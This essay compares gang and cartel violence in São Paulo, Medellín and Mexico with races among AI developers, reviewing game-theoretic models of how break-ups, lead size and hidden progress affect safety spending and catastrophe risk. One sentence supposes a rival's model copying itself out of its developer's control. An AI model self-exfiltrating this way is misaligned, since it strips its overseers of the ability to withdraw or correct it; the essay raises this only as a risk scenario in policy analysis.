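In the 1990s, small gangs in São Paulo fought over places to sell drugs, and by 1999 the homicide rate was almost 50 per 100,000 people. By 2013 it had fallen to 10. Between those years, a prison gang called the First Capital Command (PCC in Portuguese) took control of most of the city's favelas, or poor informal settlements. If splitting a dominant group causes violence, we might expect the arrival of one to reduce it.

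The PCC's power comes from the prisons, which it dominated by the early 2000s. Anyone who sells drugs in São Paulo can expect to go to prison eventually, and the PCC can protect or punish him there. It used this threat to impose rules outside prison. Nobody could kill without its permission, which usually came from inside prison, and its tribunals settled disputes.

The PCC also controlled the wholesale supply of drugs, but it did not take over the street trade. According to Biderman and colleagues, each dealer had to buy a fixed amount from the PCC and kept the profit on anything he sold beyond that. The PCC let dealers compete on price but not by violence. This helped its wholesale business, because shooting frightens customers away and raises dealers' costs, while price competition increases sales.

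In Rio de Janeiro, by contrast, three gangs each controlled both the wholesale and the street trade in their own territory. A gang that captured a neighbourhood took over the whole business there, so gangs had much more to gain from starting a war. Biderman and colleagues guessed that Rio's arrangement was more violent, but lacked the data to compare the cities.

The researchers compared favelas within São Paulo, using police reports from January 2005 to October 2009. They dated the PCC's arrival in each favela by the first time an anonymous caller to a crime hotline mentioned it there. They studied 510 favelas that the PCC reached during those years, using those it reached later as a comparison for those it reached earlier.

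After the PCC arrived, a favela had about 0.1 fewer reported violent crimes a month, a fall of 11% from the 2005 average. Most of the fall was in the more violent half of the favelas, and property crime did not change.

The 11% figure mostly concerns assaults, although it is often cited in arguments about murder. Homicides made up only about 2% of the violent crimes in the study. For homicides alone, the researchers' table shows a fall of 0.071 per favela per year, or 22% of the 2005 level, while their text gives 0.052, or 16%. The estimate in the table is not statistically significant, and its margin of error runs from a fall of nearly 60% to a rise of about 15%.

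Another weakness is that the PCC's arrival is probably dated too late in some favelas. In May 2006 the PCC launched coordinated attacks on the police, and more than 150 people died in the attacks and the police retaliation. Within two months, the share of favelas with a recorded PCC presence jumped from 46% to 74%. Some callers had probably just learned the name of a group that had been in their neighbourhood for years. According to the tables, the main estimates also control for changes over time only with a steady trend, so the effect attributed to the PCC could reflect some other change that affected the whole city in mid-2006.

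Surveys of crime victims count against the alternative explanation that people under the PCC's control became too frightened to report crimes. The share of assault victims in favelas who said they had reported the crime rose from 38% in 2003 to 54% in 2008. But the surveys cover all favelas together, so reporting could still have fallen in some of the places that the PCC entered.

### The dispute over São Paulo's other causes

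*O "Mistério de São Paulo" e o Papel do PCC* (Justus, Kahn and Cerqueira, 2016) argues that the PCC was not the main cause of the two-thirds fall in the state of São Paulo's homicide rate between 1999 and 2010. The rate began to fall years before the PCC showed its full strength in 2006, and it fell in about 500 of the state's 645 municipalities, including many where the group had little presence. Car theft and killings during robberies also declined sharply, which a ban on gang murders would not easily explain. Homicides also fell among people other than young men from poor neighbourhoods.

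There were many other possible causes. Brazil tightened its gun laws at the end of 2003. São Paulo imprisoned more people, its population aged, incomes rose and the crack epidemic subsided. Justus and colleagues cite a study estimating that a police computer system for mapping crime prevented 3,472 homicides between 2003 and 2010. In *Evaluating the Effect of Homicide Prevention Strategies in São Paulo, Brazil*, Freire (2018) used a synthetic control to evaluate the state's own policies, which he regards as the main explanation.

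Justus and colleagues also tested the PCC's role directly, using the number of attacks in each municipality in May 2006 as a measure of its local strength. They found no significant relationship between this measure and the change in the homicide rate.

Pantaleão (2025), in *Peace Dividends*, replies that this is a poor measure, because the PCC chose where to attack for strategic reasons and might have been strongest in places where it attacked nobody. He also argues that the PCC spread through the favelas mainly between 2003 and 2006, earlier than critics assume, and that homicides fell faster there than elsewhere. Using the same hotline data, he found that the PCC's arrival in an area led to more formal jobs, more registered firms and brighter lights at night, plausibly because businesses do better on safer streets.

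The objection to counting attacks is sound, so we can learn little from the null result of Justus and colleagues. But Pantaleão treats the study by Biderman and colleagues as having established that homicides fell, which that study's numbers do not support. His new results also depend on the same dates for the PCC's arrival, so an error in those dates would affect both studies.

Most likely, the PCC modestly reduced everyday violence in the favelas, and other causes were responsible for most of the fall across the state. Biderman and colleagues say the PCC's rule can be only one influence among several, because its effect was around 10% or less. The 2006 attacks also show that a dominant group can use its power to carry out attacks when the government threatens its leaders.

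### Medellín, where hundreds of gangs share a city

About 350 street gangs, called *combos*, operate in Medellín, a Colombian city of 2.6 million people. The typical combo has 15 to 40 paid members and a monopoly on selling drugs in its territory of a few blocks. Medellín is not constantly at war, as we would expect if the number of groups alone determined violence.

For *Gang rule* (2024), Blattman, Duncan and colleagues interviewed 140 members of 79 criminal groups to find out how the system works. Between 17 and 19 larger organisations, known as *razones*, rank above the combos. They provide the combos with drugs and military support, and help them coordinate prices and regulate conflicts with their neighbours. Combos usually have a long relationship with one razón, but most choose their own leaders and keep their own profits.

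The borders between combos are also old, well defined and familiar to most residents. This may prevent fights, since a gang that crosses a known line cannot claim to have made a mistake. The fairly steady years after Félix Gallardo divided up his territory in Mexico offer some support for this idea, as does Dell's finding about hostile neighbours there. But peace could also explain why Medellín's borders have lasted, since wars would have moved them.

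Most of Medellín's neighbourhoods already had combos in the 1980s and 1990s, when the city was one of the most violent in the world. So neither the gangs' existence nor their small size can explain the later calm. In the early 2000s the civil conflict in the city subsided, and the razones turned from exporting cocaine to selling drugs locally, which gave them a reason to want quiet streets.

Violence can rise when such a system loses the person who holds it together, as happened in Medellín after 2008. Diego Murillo, a former paramilitary commander known as Don Berna, had brought most of the city's gangs under his authority. He surrendered in 2005 but kept much of his control from prison, and Medellín remained fairly calm. In May 2008 Colombia extradited him to the United States. Two of his subordinates then fought for control of the organisation, and the city's homicides roughly doubled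 in 2009.

The gangs' borders and their dealings with one another did not prevent that war. The sequence also fits García-Ponce's suggestion about prison, because the violence came when Murillo lost contact with the city, three years after he was detained. But this is a single case, and it is complicated by Colombia's extradition of thirteen other paramilitary leaders on the same day, which disrupted the drug trade well beyond Medellín.

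Medellín later became much calmer even though no boss of similar standing replaced Murillo. A group of wholesalers who deal with one another regularly can apparently do some of what a single ruler does. That arrangement might be less vulnerable to the loss of one person, though it could be harder to restore once several members have fallen out.

### How the state changes the result

Criminals sometimes keep the peace because officials are protecting them. Snyder and Durán Martínez argue in *Drugs, Violence, and State-Sponsored Protection Rackets in Mexico and Colombia* that illegal markets are not inherently violent, and that the level of violence depends on who provides protection. In a state-sponsored protection racket, officials take a share of a criminal group's profits in return for ignoring its business or enforcing the law only against its rivals. The group then needs fewer gunmen,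 and it could lose its protection if it causes trouble. This describes Mexico's old arrangement well, and it implies that an honest reform could start a war by ending the protection.

Corruption does not always limit violence. Biderman and colleagues describe police officers in Rio who sold protection to gangs and attacked those that did not pay, which added another side to the fighting. Protection seems more likely to keep the peace when the provider can restrain all the groups involved, as Mexico's ruling party once could.

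The state can also discourage violence without taking bribes, by responding more harshly to more violent groups. Medellín's gang leaders told Blattman and colleagues that they tried hard to avoid homicides. Ordinary patrol officers might accept a small payment to leave a gang alone, but a killing brought in specialised police whom the gang could neither bribe nor intimidate, and drug sales suffered.

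Blattman and colleagues tested part of this account. In 1987 the city redrew its administrative districts, which left some blocks closer to a police station and municipal offices than nearly identical blocks across the new border. Over the next three decades the city greatly expanded its security forces. In 2019 residents of blocks 400 metres closer to them reported 23% more gang rule, meaning that the combo more often stopped fights, punished thieves or settled disputes. The effect appeared mainly near profitable drug markets.

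So the gangs with the most to lose from police attention did more to keep order, as their leaders had said. But the study measured how often gangs intervened in disputes, not killings. Its findings also suggest that attacking the gangs' income is risky, because a gang with no drug profits to protect has less reason to keep its neighbourhood quiet. Blattman and colleagues note that gangs in El Salvador, which has almost no retail drug trade, have done little to keep order and rely heavily on extortion.

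Benjamin Lessing, a political scientist who worked on the Medellín study, developed the general argument in *Making Peace in Drug Wars* (2017), which compares Colombia, Mexico and Brazil. He argues that cracking down on every cartel, regardless of how it behaves, gives none of them a reason to limit their violence. If the police instead reserve their harshest treatment for the most violent groups, cartels can protect themselves by being less violent.

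The same amount of policing can have opposite effects, depending on which bosses it targets. Suppose a gang boss earns 10 a month while he is at peace with a rival. He could attack and seize goods worth 50, but he would then earn nothing more. If he has a 10% chance of losing his position each month, he can expect to last ten months, so peace is worth 100 to him and he does not attack. If the police pursue all bosses harder and the monthly chance rises to 25%, he can expect to last only four months, so peace is worth 40 and he attacks. If the police had saved the extra effort for bosses who attack, peace would still be worth 100 to him.

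García-Ponce cites research finding that the kingpin strategy can make criminal bosses more short-sighted and more likely to break peaceful agreements, which fits the middle part of this example. He also recommends that the Mexican government base its actions on how criminal groups behave.

However, Lessing's argument is mainly about violence between cartels and the state, which accounted for few of Mexico's drug-related deaths. Conditional enforcement could work the same way against rival gangs, but only if the police can tell who started a fight. They often can in a city with two large cartels, but it would be much harder with dozens of small gangs that each have a reason to blame another. Splitting a criminal group may therefore weaken one of the better methods of controlling the resulting gangs.

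None of the four conditions below has strong evidence behind it.

| Condition | Main evidence | Main weakness | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear succession | The Jalisco cartel had not split nine months after its leader's death | A recent case, in a cartel whose regional commanders already had wide autonomy | Anecdotal |
| Settled boundaries | Dell found more killings beside rivals than beside allies; Medellín's gang borders are old and well known | Peace may preserve borders, and Medellín's did not prevent a war after 2008 | Suggestive |
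| A surviving coordinator | Biderman and colleagues found less violent crime under the PCC; Medellín's homicides rose after Murillo's extradition | The effect on homicides in São Paulo is uncertain, and Medellín is one case | Suggestive |
| Conditional enforcement | Blattman and colleagues found that gangs closer to the police kept more order | The study did not measure killings | Suggestive |

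## How the number of developers changes the choice between speed and safety

The largest difference between criminal groups and AI developers is that an AI catastrophe would also harm the developer that caused it, while a cartel aims its violence at rivals and may come out of the fight stronger. This gives a developer a reason for caution that a cartel at war lacks.

Gangs share a danger too, so the difference is smaller than it looks. As in Schelling's hijacking example, one gang's violence can provoke a police crackdown on all of them, but many gangs fight anyway. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) applies the same model to this problem and to AI development.

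Developers can have a reason to race even when a catastrophe would harm them all. Suppose a developer's business is worth 100, and a catastrophe would destroy both it and its only rival. Skipping a month of tests raises the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, an expected loss of 1 for the developer. It also raises the developer's chance of winning a contract worth 50 by ten points, an expected gain of 5. So the developer skips the tests, and its rival does the same for the same reason. Their chances of winning the contract are then back where they started, but both face two extra percentage points of risk.

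*Racing to Ruin* (2026) models this mistake formally. Two firms develop a technology that could permanently end both their profits. In equilibrium, each firm decides whether to advance as if its competitor's technology will not change, so it consistently overestimates the profit from advancing. The firms stop only when even this overestimated profit no longer outweighs the risk.

Competition does not weaken every kind of safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market in which one company supplies an AI model to competing firms that build products on it. These firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, presumably because a customer who dislikes a toxic chatbot can choose another. The supplier may invest too little because it does not receive the full value of its safety work.

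A frontier developer is in the supplier's position. Switching to a careful developer gives customers little protection from a catastrophe, because they are still exposed to the careless one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the related point that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

### An early model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Later work on AI races still cites this simple model, usually in its 2016 journal version. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The losers' safety levels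 don't affect this risk.

How fierce the race is depends on two numbers. The first, μ, is how much skill matters compared with cutting corners on safety. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the winner and a team gains little by cutting corners. The second, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity (e), is how much a team minds losing to another team. It ranges from 0, if the team does not care who wins, to 1, if the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

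Suppose there are n teams, all with safety level s, and nobody knows how capable any team is. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. The expected gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en). If μ and e are both 1, then s = 1/n, and the chance of disaster (1 − s) is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 80% with five. Safety falls as teams are added because each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own victory more dangerous.

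If every team knows every other team's capability, the results are slightly worse, at 67%, 75% and 83%. The most capable team always wins, and it is only as careful as its margin over the second team allows. With more teams, that margin is smaller on average.

More teams can reduce the danger in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ at 10 and e at 1, the formula gives a 1.3% chance of disaster for two teams and 0.5% for five. Only weak teams take risks under these conditions, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

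That exception is of little use to a court. Armstrong and colleagues considered dividing teams, and thought it would help "only ... in very specific situations", and only if the teams could somehow forget each other's capabilities. That condition would be hard to meet after a breakup, because the engineers at the two successor companies would have been colleagues until the split.

The model also makes break-ups look safer by assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) describes the alternative, in which each developer has its own independent chance of causing one. Suppose each developer has a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster. If only the winner can cause one, the industry's chance of avoiding it is also 90%, however many developers there are. If any developer can cause one, that chance falls to 81% with two developers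 and 73% with three, even though each is as careful as before. The second assumption seems more realistic for accidents during development, because a company can lose control of a model without finishing first.

### Sharing out a fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) focuses on money and chips, which Armstrong and colleagues leave out. In its model, companies race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or above the human level. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises its chance of being first, while putting more into safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays the company's arrival at AGI.

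When more companies divide the same total resources, they put a larger fraction into speed. The industry's combined speed rises, and so does the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives.

Suppose a dominant developer has 100 units of resources and spends 60 on speed and 40 on safety. A court then splits it into two companies with 50 units each. Because each company now has a close rival, it spends 35 on speed and 15 on safety. Each moves more slowly than the original developer did, but total spending on speed rises from 60 to 70, and total spending on safety falls from 40 to 30.

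Powerful AI does not necessarily arrive sooner as a result. Two teams with 35 units each may repeat each other's experiments, and if AI research has large economies of scale, they could be slower than one team with 60. Either way, the safety budget has shrunk, and the two safety teams may also duplicate each other's work, which would reduce useful safety research by more than the budget cut alone.

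Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a company can expect to gain from achieving AGI only when the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, companies still race even though the prize has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained why in a 2026 article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy. If other companies are racing and a catastrophe would hit everyone, a company that stays out is still exposed to the catastrophe and gives up its chance of winning.

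Suppose winning is worth 100 if all goes well, a catastrophe is worth −100 to every company, and the chance of catastrophe is 60%. The winner can expect 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20, so every company would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival is going to build it regardless, staying out is worth −60. Competing on equal terms is worth 0.4 × 50 − 60 = −40, provided that the company's entry hardly changes the risk, so the company competes. This may be why some heads of AI companies warn about the danger and ask for regulation while spending billions of dollars on development.

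A break-up increases the number of companies and leaves each with fewer resources. More resources per company always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on risk reverses once the number of companies passes the critical size. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, extra resources may improve safety when there are few companies, because each can then work on safety as well as speed. So splitting a dominant developer in a concentrated market may raise the risk through both new rivalry and tighter budgets. In a crowded market, tighter budgets would lower the risk and offset part of the harm from rivalry. If total resources stay fixed, fragmentation raises the risk on balance.

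No one knows the critical size for real developers. It must depend on how large the prize and the danger are, and people disagree enormously about both.

### What a month of delay costs a developer

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the reasons for racing and quantifies each. Its model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers. Because the safety share is fixed, racing harms safety by leaving less time for safety research, not by diverting computing power from it.

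Time matters because safety knowledge accumulates. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research removes almost two-thirds of the danger at every later stage. But delay also adds risk, because people spend longer living with AI systems that may already be dangerous. Gan calls the net benefit the value of a month, V. If V is 8.3%, one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard, a running total of the risk, by 0.083. If three developers all arrived a month later, that would cut a 75% chance of catastrophe to about 73%.

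Now take one of N equal developers and let it consider arriving a month later by itself.

A developer that delays makes only its own work safer. Gan assumes that each developer produces 1/N of the industry's hazard, so the reduction in hazard is V/N. Every developer benefits from that reduction, but the one that delays counts only the benefit to itself.

But the developer receives its final payoff a month later, which reduces the payoff's present value by a fraction r, where r is the monthly discount rate.

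A developer that delays also becomes less likely to win. Every developer that survives has a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize, Π, for commercial leadership. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how much arriving early matters. For a developer level with its rivals, a month's delay lowers the chance of winning by about κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N). Multiplying this by Π and dividing by the developer's expected payoff, Π/N + B, gives the fraction of that payoff it loses. This fraction is κ(N − 1)π/N, where π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain.

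The developer is indifferent when the benefit equals the two costs, or V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives Gan's condition:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Developers keep speeding up until the value of a month rises to equal the right-hand side. If a rule bound all the developers at once, the right-hand side would be only r, because they would all arrive together and one of them would win the prize whatever the date. Racing adds (N − 1)r through the hazard externality and κ(N − 1)π through the contest for the prize.

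Gan sets r at 0.25% a month, κ at 7.5% a month and the prize at three times B. These values give a π of 0.5 with three developers. Discounting then adds 0.25% to the hurdle, the hazard externality 0.5% and the contest 7.5%, for a total of 8.3% after rounding. With two developers, π is 0.6 and the hurdle is 5.0%. With four, the hurdle is 10.6%.

| Developers | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
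|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, or a common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

These figures come from illustrative inputs and are not estimates of the real danger. Most of the values in the row for three developers are inputs. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers use half their computing power for research, and chose κ so that the model would produce that share.

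Other inputs give very different numbers. If arriving early matters half as much, three developers spend 8% on research and the chance of catastrophe is 49%. If full-speed development carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, a much smaller gain than in the table. If safety researchers learned nothing over time, delay would only add exposure, so developers would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

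The 7.5% and 0.5% also make the split between the two causes look clearer than it is. Three developers would spend 0.33% of their computing power on research without the contest and 3.1% without the hazard externality. With both, they spend 50%, because a developer that ignores most of the hazard gives more weight to every private advantage of speed. Gan averages over the two orders of removing the causes and attributes 65% of the extra risk from racing to the contest, or 44% if full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe.

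Requiring developers to do more safety research would help less than one might expect, because they would respond to the lower danger by doing more of their other research. If all three had to raise the share of their computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. They would increase their other research to the remaining 75%, leaving no computing power to serve customers.

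The largest jump in the table is from one developer to two, which is the change that breaking up a true monopolist would make. The jump is probably exaggerated, because the sole developer in the model has no reason to hurry except a 3% annual discount rate. A real monopolist would also have impatient investors, foreign competitors and the fear of new entrants, so it would already be moving much faster.

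Gan's common rule also leaves out the public's losses, which even a sole developer has little reason to count. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) work out that a monopolist releases a product at the right time for society when the harm it does not pay for, divided by the harm it does pay for, equals the benefit to consumers divided by its profit. Suppose a company would pay for 10 out of 100 in damage, which makes the first ratio 9. If it keeps 10 in profit while its customers gain 90, the second ratio is also 9, and its interests match society's. If the customers gain only 30, the second ratio falls to 3, and the company releases too early even without a competitor.

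### Whether a third or fourth developer makes things worse

Gan's table assumes that, at a given speed, the industry's total hazard is the same whether it has two developers or ten. Each added developer therefore reduces the others' share of the hazard, which gives them less reason to slow down.

If each developer instead brings a fixed hazard of its own, the contest incentive peaks at three developers. Gan's formula for this case gives hurdles of 7.5% for two developers, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. As the field grows, each developer's expected share of the prize shrinks compared with the business it would have anyway, so it has less to gain from hurrying. Each might then slow down slightly, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one developer to five, because each additional developer brings its own hazard.

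In Polborn's model, two competitors are the worst case, and each additional one makes the outcome safer. This appears to conflict with the paper he later wrote with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda. Developers in the model choose how tightly to restrict their technology. Looser restrictions make it more powerful, but past some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. The risk depends only on the loosest restrictions that any developer chooses.

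He argues that adding competitors weakens a company's reason to be reckless, because a slightly stronger product is less likely to beat nine rivals than one. The main reason for care remains as strong, because dying is equally bad for a company however many others die with it.

In Polborn's example, winning is worth a tenth as much to a company as avoiding catastrophe, and making a product 10% stronger improves its odds against a rival by a third. The chance of catastrophe is then 6.7% with two companies, 6.1% with three, 5.2% with four and 2.6% with ten. If the same 10% advantage makes the odds 17 times better, the figures are 42%, 39%, 35% and 21%. The risk therefore depends far more on how much a small advantage improves the odds than on whether there are two companies or four. These figures assume that companies settle on the safest equilibrium, but there is always another in which every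 company is as reckless as possible.

The two papers differ mainly in whether safety uses up resources. In Polborn's earlier model, safety restrictions require no money or chips, so dividing a budget among more companies cannot leave too little for safety. In the later one, speed and safety compete for the same resources. The later paper is the better guide to a break-up, because a break-up divides real budgets.

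Another of Polborn's results counts against break-ups. The most reckless company alone determines how much restraint the industry can sustain, because if it would loosen its restrictions, the others do better by loosening theirs too. Each split puts another management team in charge of a frontier model, which raises the chance that at least one team is reckless.

In most of these models, therefore, going from one developer to two is dangerous, but the results differ for going from three to four. The argument against breaking up a monopolist is stronger than the argument against splitting one of several rivals.

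### If developers published everything

In Gan's model, the race disappears if every developer publishes its capability findings fully and immediately. They then all work from a shared frontier, so none can get ahead. The hazard externality disappears too, because one developer's research moves all the others forward by the same amount. A developer that contributes a little more brings everyone's arrival date closer and raises the hazard for everyone, including itself, in the same proportion. Each developer therefore weighs the full danger against its own impatience, and together they settle at the pace a common rule would set.

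Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals tends to make a race more dangerous, but they were considering a team that knows how far ahead a rival is and cannot copy it. In Gan's case the team has whatever the rival has, so the two findings need not conflict.

Real publication would fall well short of the ideal, because developers would publish some research late and keep some private. A developer that publishes six months late has a six-month head start, which brings back part of the race. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who would see whatever was published, and people who might use published methods to do harm. A court could order the two successor companies to share their research with each other, but that would remove only the race between them, and both would still be racing other developers.

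### Dividing the parent's chips and copying its model

In Gan's model, each added developer brings its own computing power, so going from two developers to three increases the industry's supply of chips by half. A break-up adds no chips, so the table above describes new companies entering the market better than it describes a break-up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use a fixed pool, which matches a break-up more closely.

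Gan's formulas still give a rough estimate of how much dividing the chips would slow each successor. They assume that quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the pace of progress. A developer that spends half its computing power on research takes 18 months to cross the takeoff period. With half as many chips and the same research share, it would take about 22 months. A successor that could neglect its customers would recover nearly all of the lost time by raising its research share from 50% to 95%, which would bring the total to a little over 18 months. If progress depends more heavily on computing power than Gan assumes, the delay would be longer and harder to make up.

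The successors would also start with copies of the same model, which would affect how they race. Choi and colleagues compare one company with two whose products have correlated safety, meaning that if one product is unsafe, the other probably is too. Each company can release its product now or spend a period testing it. The first to release gains a larger market share, and everyone learns from the release whether the product is safe.

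A premature release is generally more likely when the safety of the two companies' products is correlated. Going first is most valuable when both products turn out to be safe and the rival would otherwise have taken half the market, which happens more often when the products are similar. A company may also release early only because it expects its rival to, even though both would be content to wait if each trusted the other to wait.

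An exception arises when the two products are identical and private testing reveals little. Each company would then like the other to release first and find out whether the product is safe. Both may wait, or only one may release, even when their joint profits would be higher if both released. Successor companies with copies of one model come close to this case, and current safety tests may not catch everything. A break-up could therefore plausibly make each successor more hesitant to release, at least until their models diverge.

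However, Choi and colleagues assume that a company can withdraw an unsafe product after the first period and so prevent further harm. This is reasonable for a faulty chatbot. But if a rival's model copies itself out of the company's control, it is too late to withdraw it by the time everyone learns that it is unsafe. A developer that takes this possibility seriously has no reason to want a competitor to release first.

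### Equal rivals

There is little direct evidence on whether anyone behaves as these models predict when the number of competitors changes. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI models play a race game in groups of two to five. In each round, a player chose a safe move worth one step or an unsafe move worth one and a half. The player furthest ahead at the end won a prize of 100, but risked losing everything, with a probability that depended on how often it had chosen the unsafe move. In races of three to five players, unsafe play did not rise steadily with group size, and the pattern varied from one AI model to another.

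The experiment is exploratory. Some of the models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated their expected payoffs. The game also omits the risk of a shared catastrophe, which matters most here, because an unsafe winner loses only its own earnings. The results are therefore some evidence about gambling under competition, but very little about racing when everyone bears the risk.

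The theoretical models are also limited because their companies are nearly all alike. Gan's developers have the same computing power and arrive at the same time. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model differ in capability, but the model draws each team's capability at random from the same range. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two identical players, though it notes that the real race may have more, including private companies and smaller states. However, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows one of two firms to be ahead, which changes the incentives of both.

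Governments break up a company because it dominates its rivals. Modeling a breakup as a change from one firm to two equal firms leaves out those rivals, which trailed the original company and still trail its successors.

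## How the size of the leader's lead changes the effect of a break-up

A break-up changes both the number of leading developers and how close they are to each other. If the parent was a year ahead of everyone else, its two successors start level with each other and still a year ahead of the other developers. Those developers may then start to catch up, because each successor has fewer chips and staff than the parent had.

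A break-up may give a trailing AI developer a reason to hurry if first place used to look out of reach. Similarly, in Mexico, violence rose most where a weakened drug cartel had a hostile neighbour. An AI developer cannot seize a rival's business by force, but it can hire the rival's researchers and win its customers.

People often assume that a lead makes a developer more careful, because it can stop to test an AI system and still be first. Two models from the previous section support this to very different degrees. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when every team knows the others' capability, the strongest team is only as careful as its lead over the second team allows. If a break-up created two successors with identical AI systems, neither would have a lead, so the model, taken literally, predicts that both would skip safety work altogether.

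Gan's formula gives a milder answer. With two developers and Gan's baseline inputs, a one-month delay by either developer lowers its chance of winning by 1.9 percentage points if the two are level, 1.5 points if one is a year ahead and 0.4 points if one is three years ahead. On these numbers, a lead of a few months hardly reduces the pressure on either to race, and only a lead of several years comes close to removing it.

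### When a leader stops and waits

Neither calculation lets a developer react when its rival slows down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that can each see what the other has done and adjust their speed at any moment, anywhere between a standstill and full speed.

In this model, safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' full speed, and sets a threshold for how capable an AI system can safely be at each date. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below this threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows. A firm is racing if it advances at full speed, and pacing if it advances only as fast as the safety threshold.

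The results are easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profit by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 15%. Suppose also that safety research moves at half of full speed, and that the chance of disaster is the same however far the leader is above the threshold.

If both firms race instead of pacing, each makes an extra half-year of progress every year. A full year of progress by both is worth a net 5% to each firm, so the extra half-year adds 2.5% to annual profit growth. When the annual chance of disaster is below 2.5%, racing is worth more than the safety it gives up. Fudenberg and Koh show that two level firms cannot keep pacing permanently under these conditions, because either could do better by racing, however the other responded.

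Suppose the leader expects its rival to race no matter what. By slowing to the safe pace, the leader loses half a year of its own progress every year, or 10% of annual profit growth. The rival's progress hurts it equally whether or not the leader slows. If the annual chance of disaster is above 10%, the leader therefore does better by slowing down for a while, so pacing, rather than a permanent race, is the only stable outcome.

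Between 2.5% and 10%, racing and pacing are both stable. Both firms prefer to pace, but each will race if it expects the other to.

A leader that slows down also gives up its lead. The follower keeps racing until it catches up, and the two then pace side by side if the follower is willing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows for a rival that keeps racing after catching up earns 1.5% less than if it had never slowed, which is enough to make it race from the start.

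The larger the lead, the more the leader loses by waiting. With the invented numbers and a 10% discount rate, a leader on the safety threshold that faces a 3% annual chance of disaster will wait for a follower up to about five months of full-speed progress behind. If the annual chance of disaster is 5%, it will wait for a follower up to 2.3 years behind. If the follower is further behind than that, the leader races and keeps its lead, even if the follower would have been willing to pace. In this range of risk, a long lead makes the leader less careful, contrary to the usual assumption.

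The two models give different results because they make different assumptions about what a lead is worth. In Gan's model, much of the reward is a prize for winning, so a developer with a comfortable lead can give up some of it and probably still win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the race has no end, and every month of lead brings in extra profit for as long as the firm keeps it. Real developers probably face some of both kinds of reward.

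A model with two firms cannot represent a break-up directly, but it suggests two opposing effects. The danger depends on the most advanced firm, so a leader can reduce it by stopping on its own. If two firms are equally advanced and only one stops, the danger stays the same. A break-up would therefore remove the leader's ability to make the frontier safer alone. But equally advanced firms have no lead to lose, so the successors might pace even if the parent was too far ahead to wait for anyone and would have raced.

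Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because firms give up less growth to stay safe. If safety research moved at 80% of full speed in the example, the two limits would fall from 2.5% and 10% to 1% and 4%. If the successors duplicated each other's safety work and slowed progress to 40%, the limits would rise to 3% and 12%, and racing would be stable over a wider range of risks.

The model leaves out the main reason to value a lead, which is that a company can use the time for safety research. Its safety threshold rises at the same rate whatever the firms do. The model also assumes that firms care only about their own profits, and any concern for the public would make pacing easier. If safety research has fallen far behind, the leader would lose so much profit by waiting for it to catch up that it races even when the danger is considerable.

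### Progress that rivals cannot see

Developers often use a model internally for months before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh include this delay by assuming that a firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed time, when the rival deploys its new model.

The delay matters because, at middling levels of risk, each firm keeps pacing for fear that if it races, its rival will too. A firm that secretly speeds up has a head start by the time its rival finds out. If a firm doing safety research moves at half of full speed, a year of hidden racing produces a six-month lead. Both firms then go at full speed, so the rival cannot close the gap, and the firm that cheated earns higher profits until a disaster ends them.

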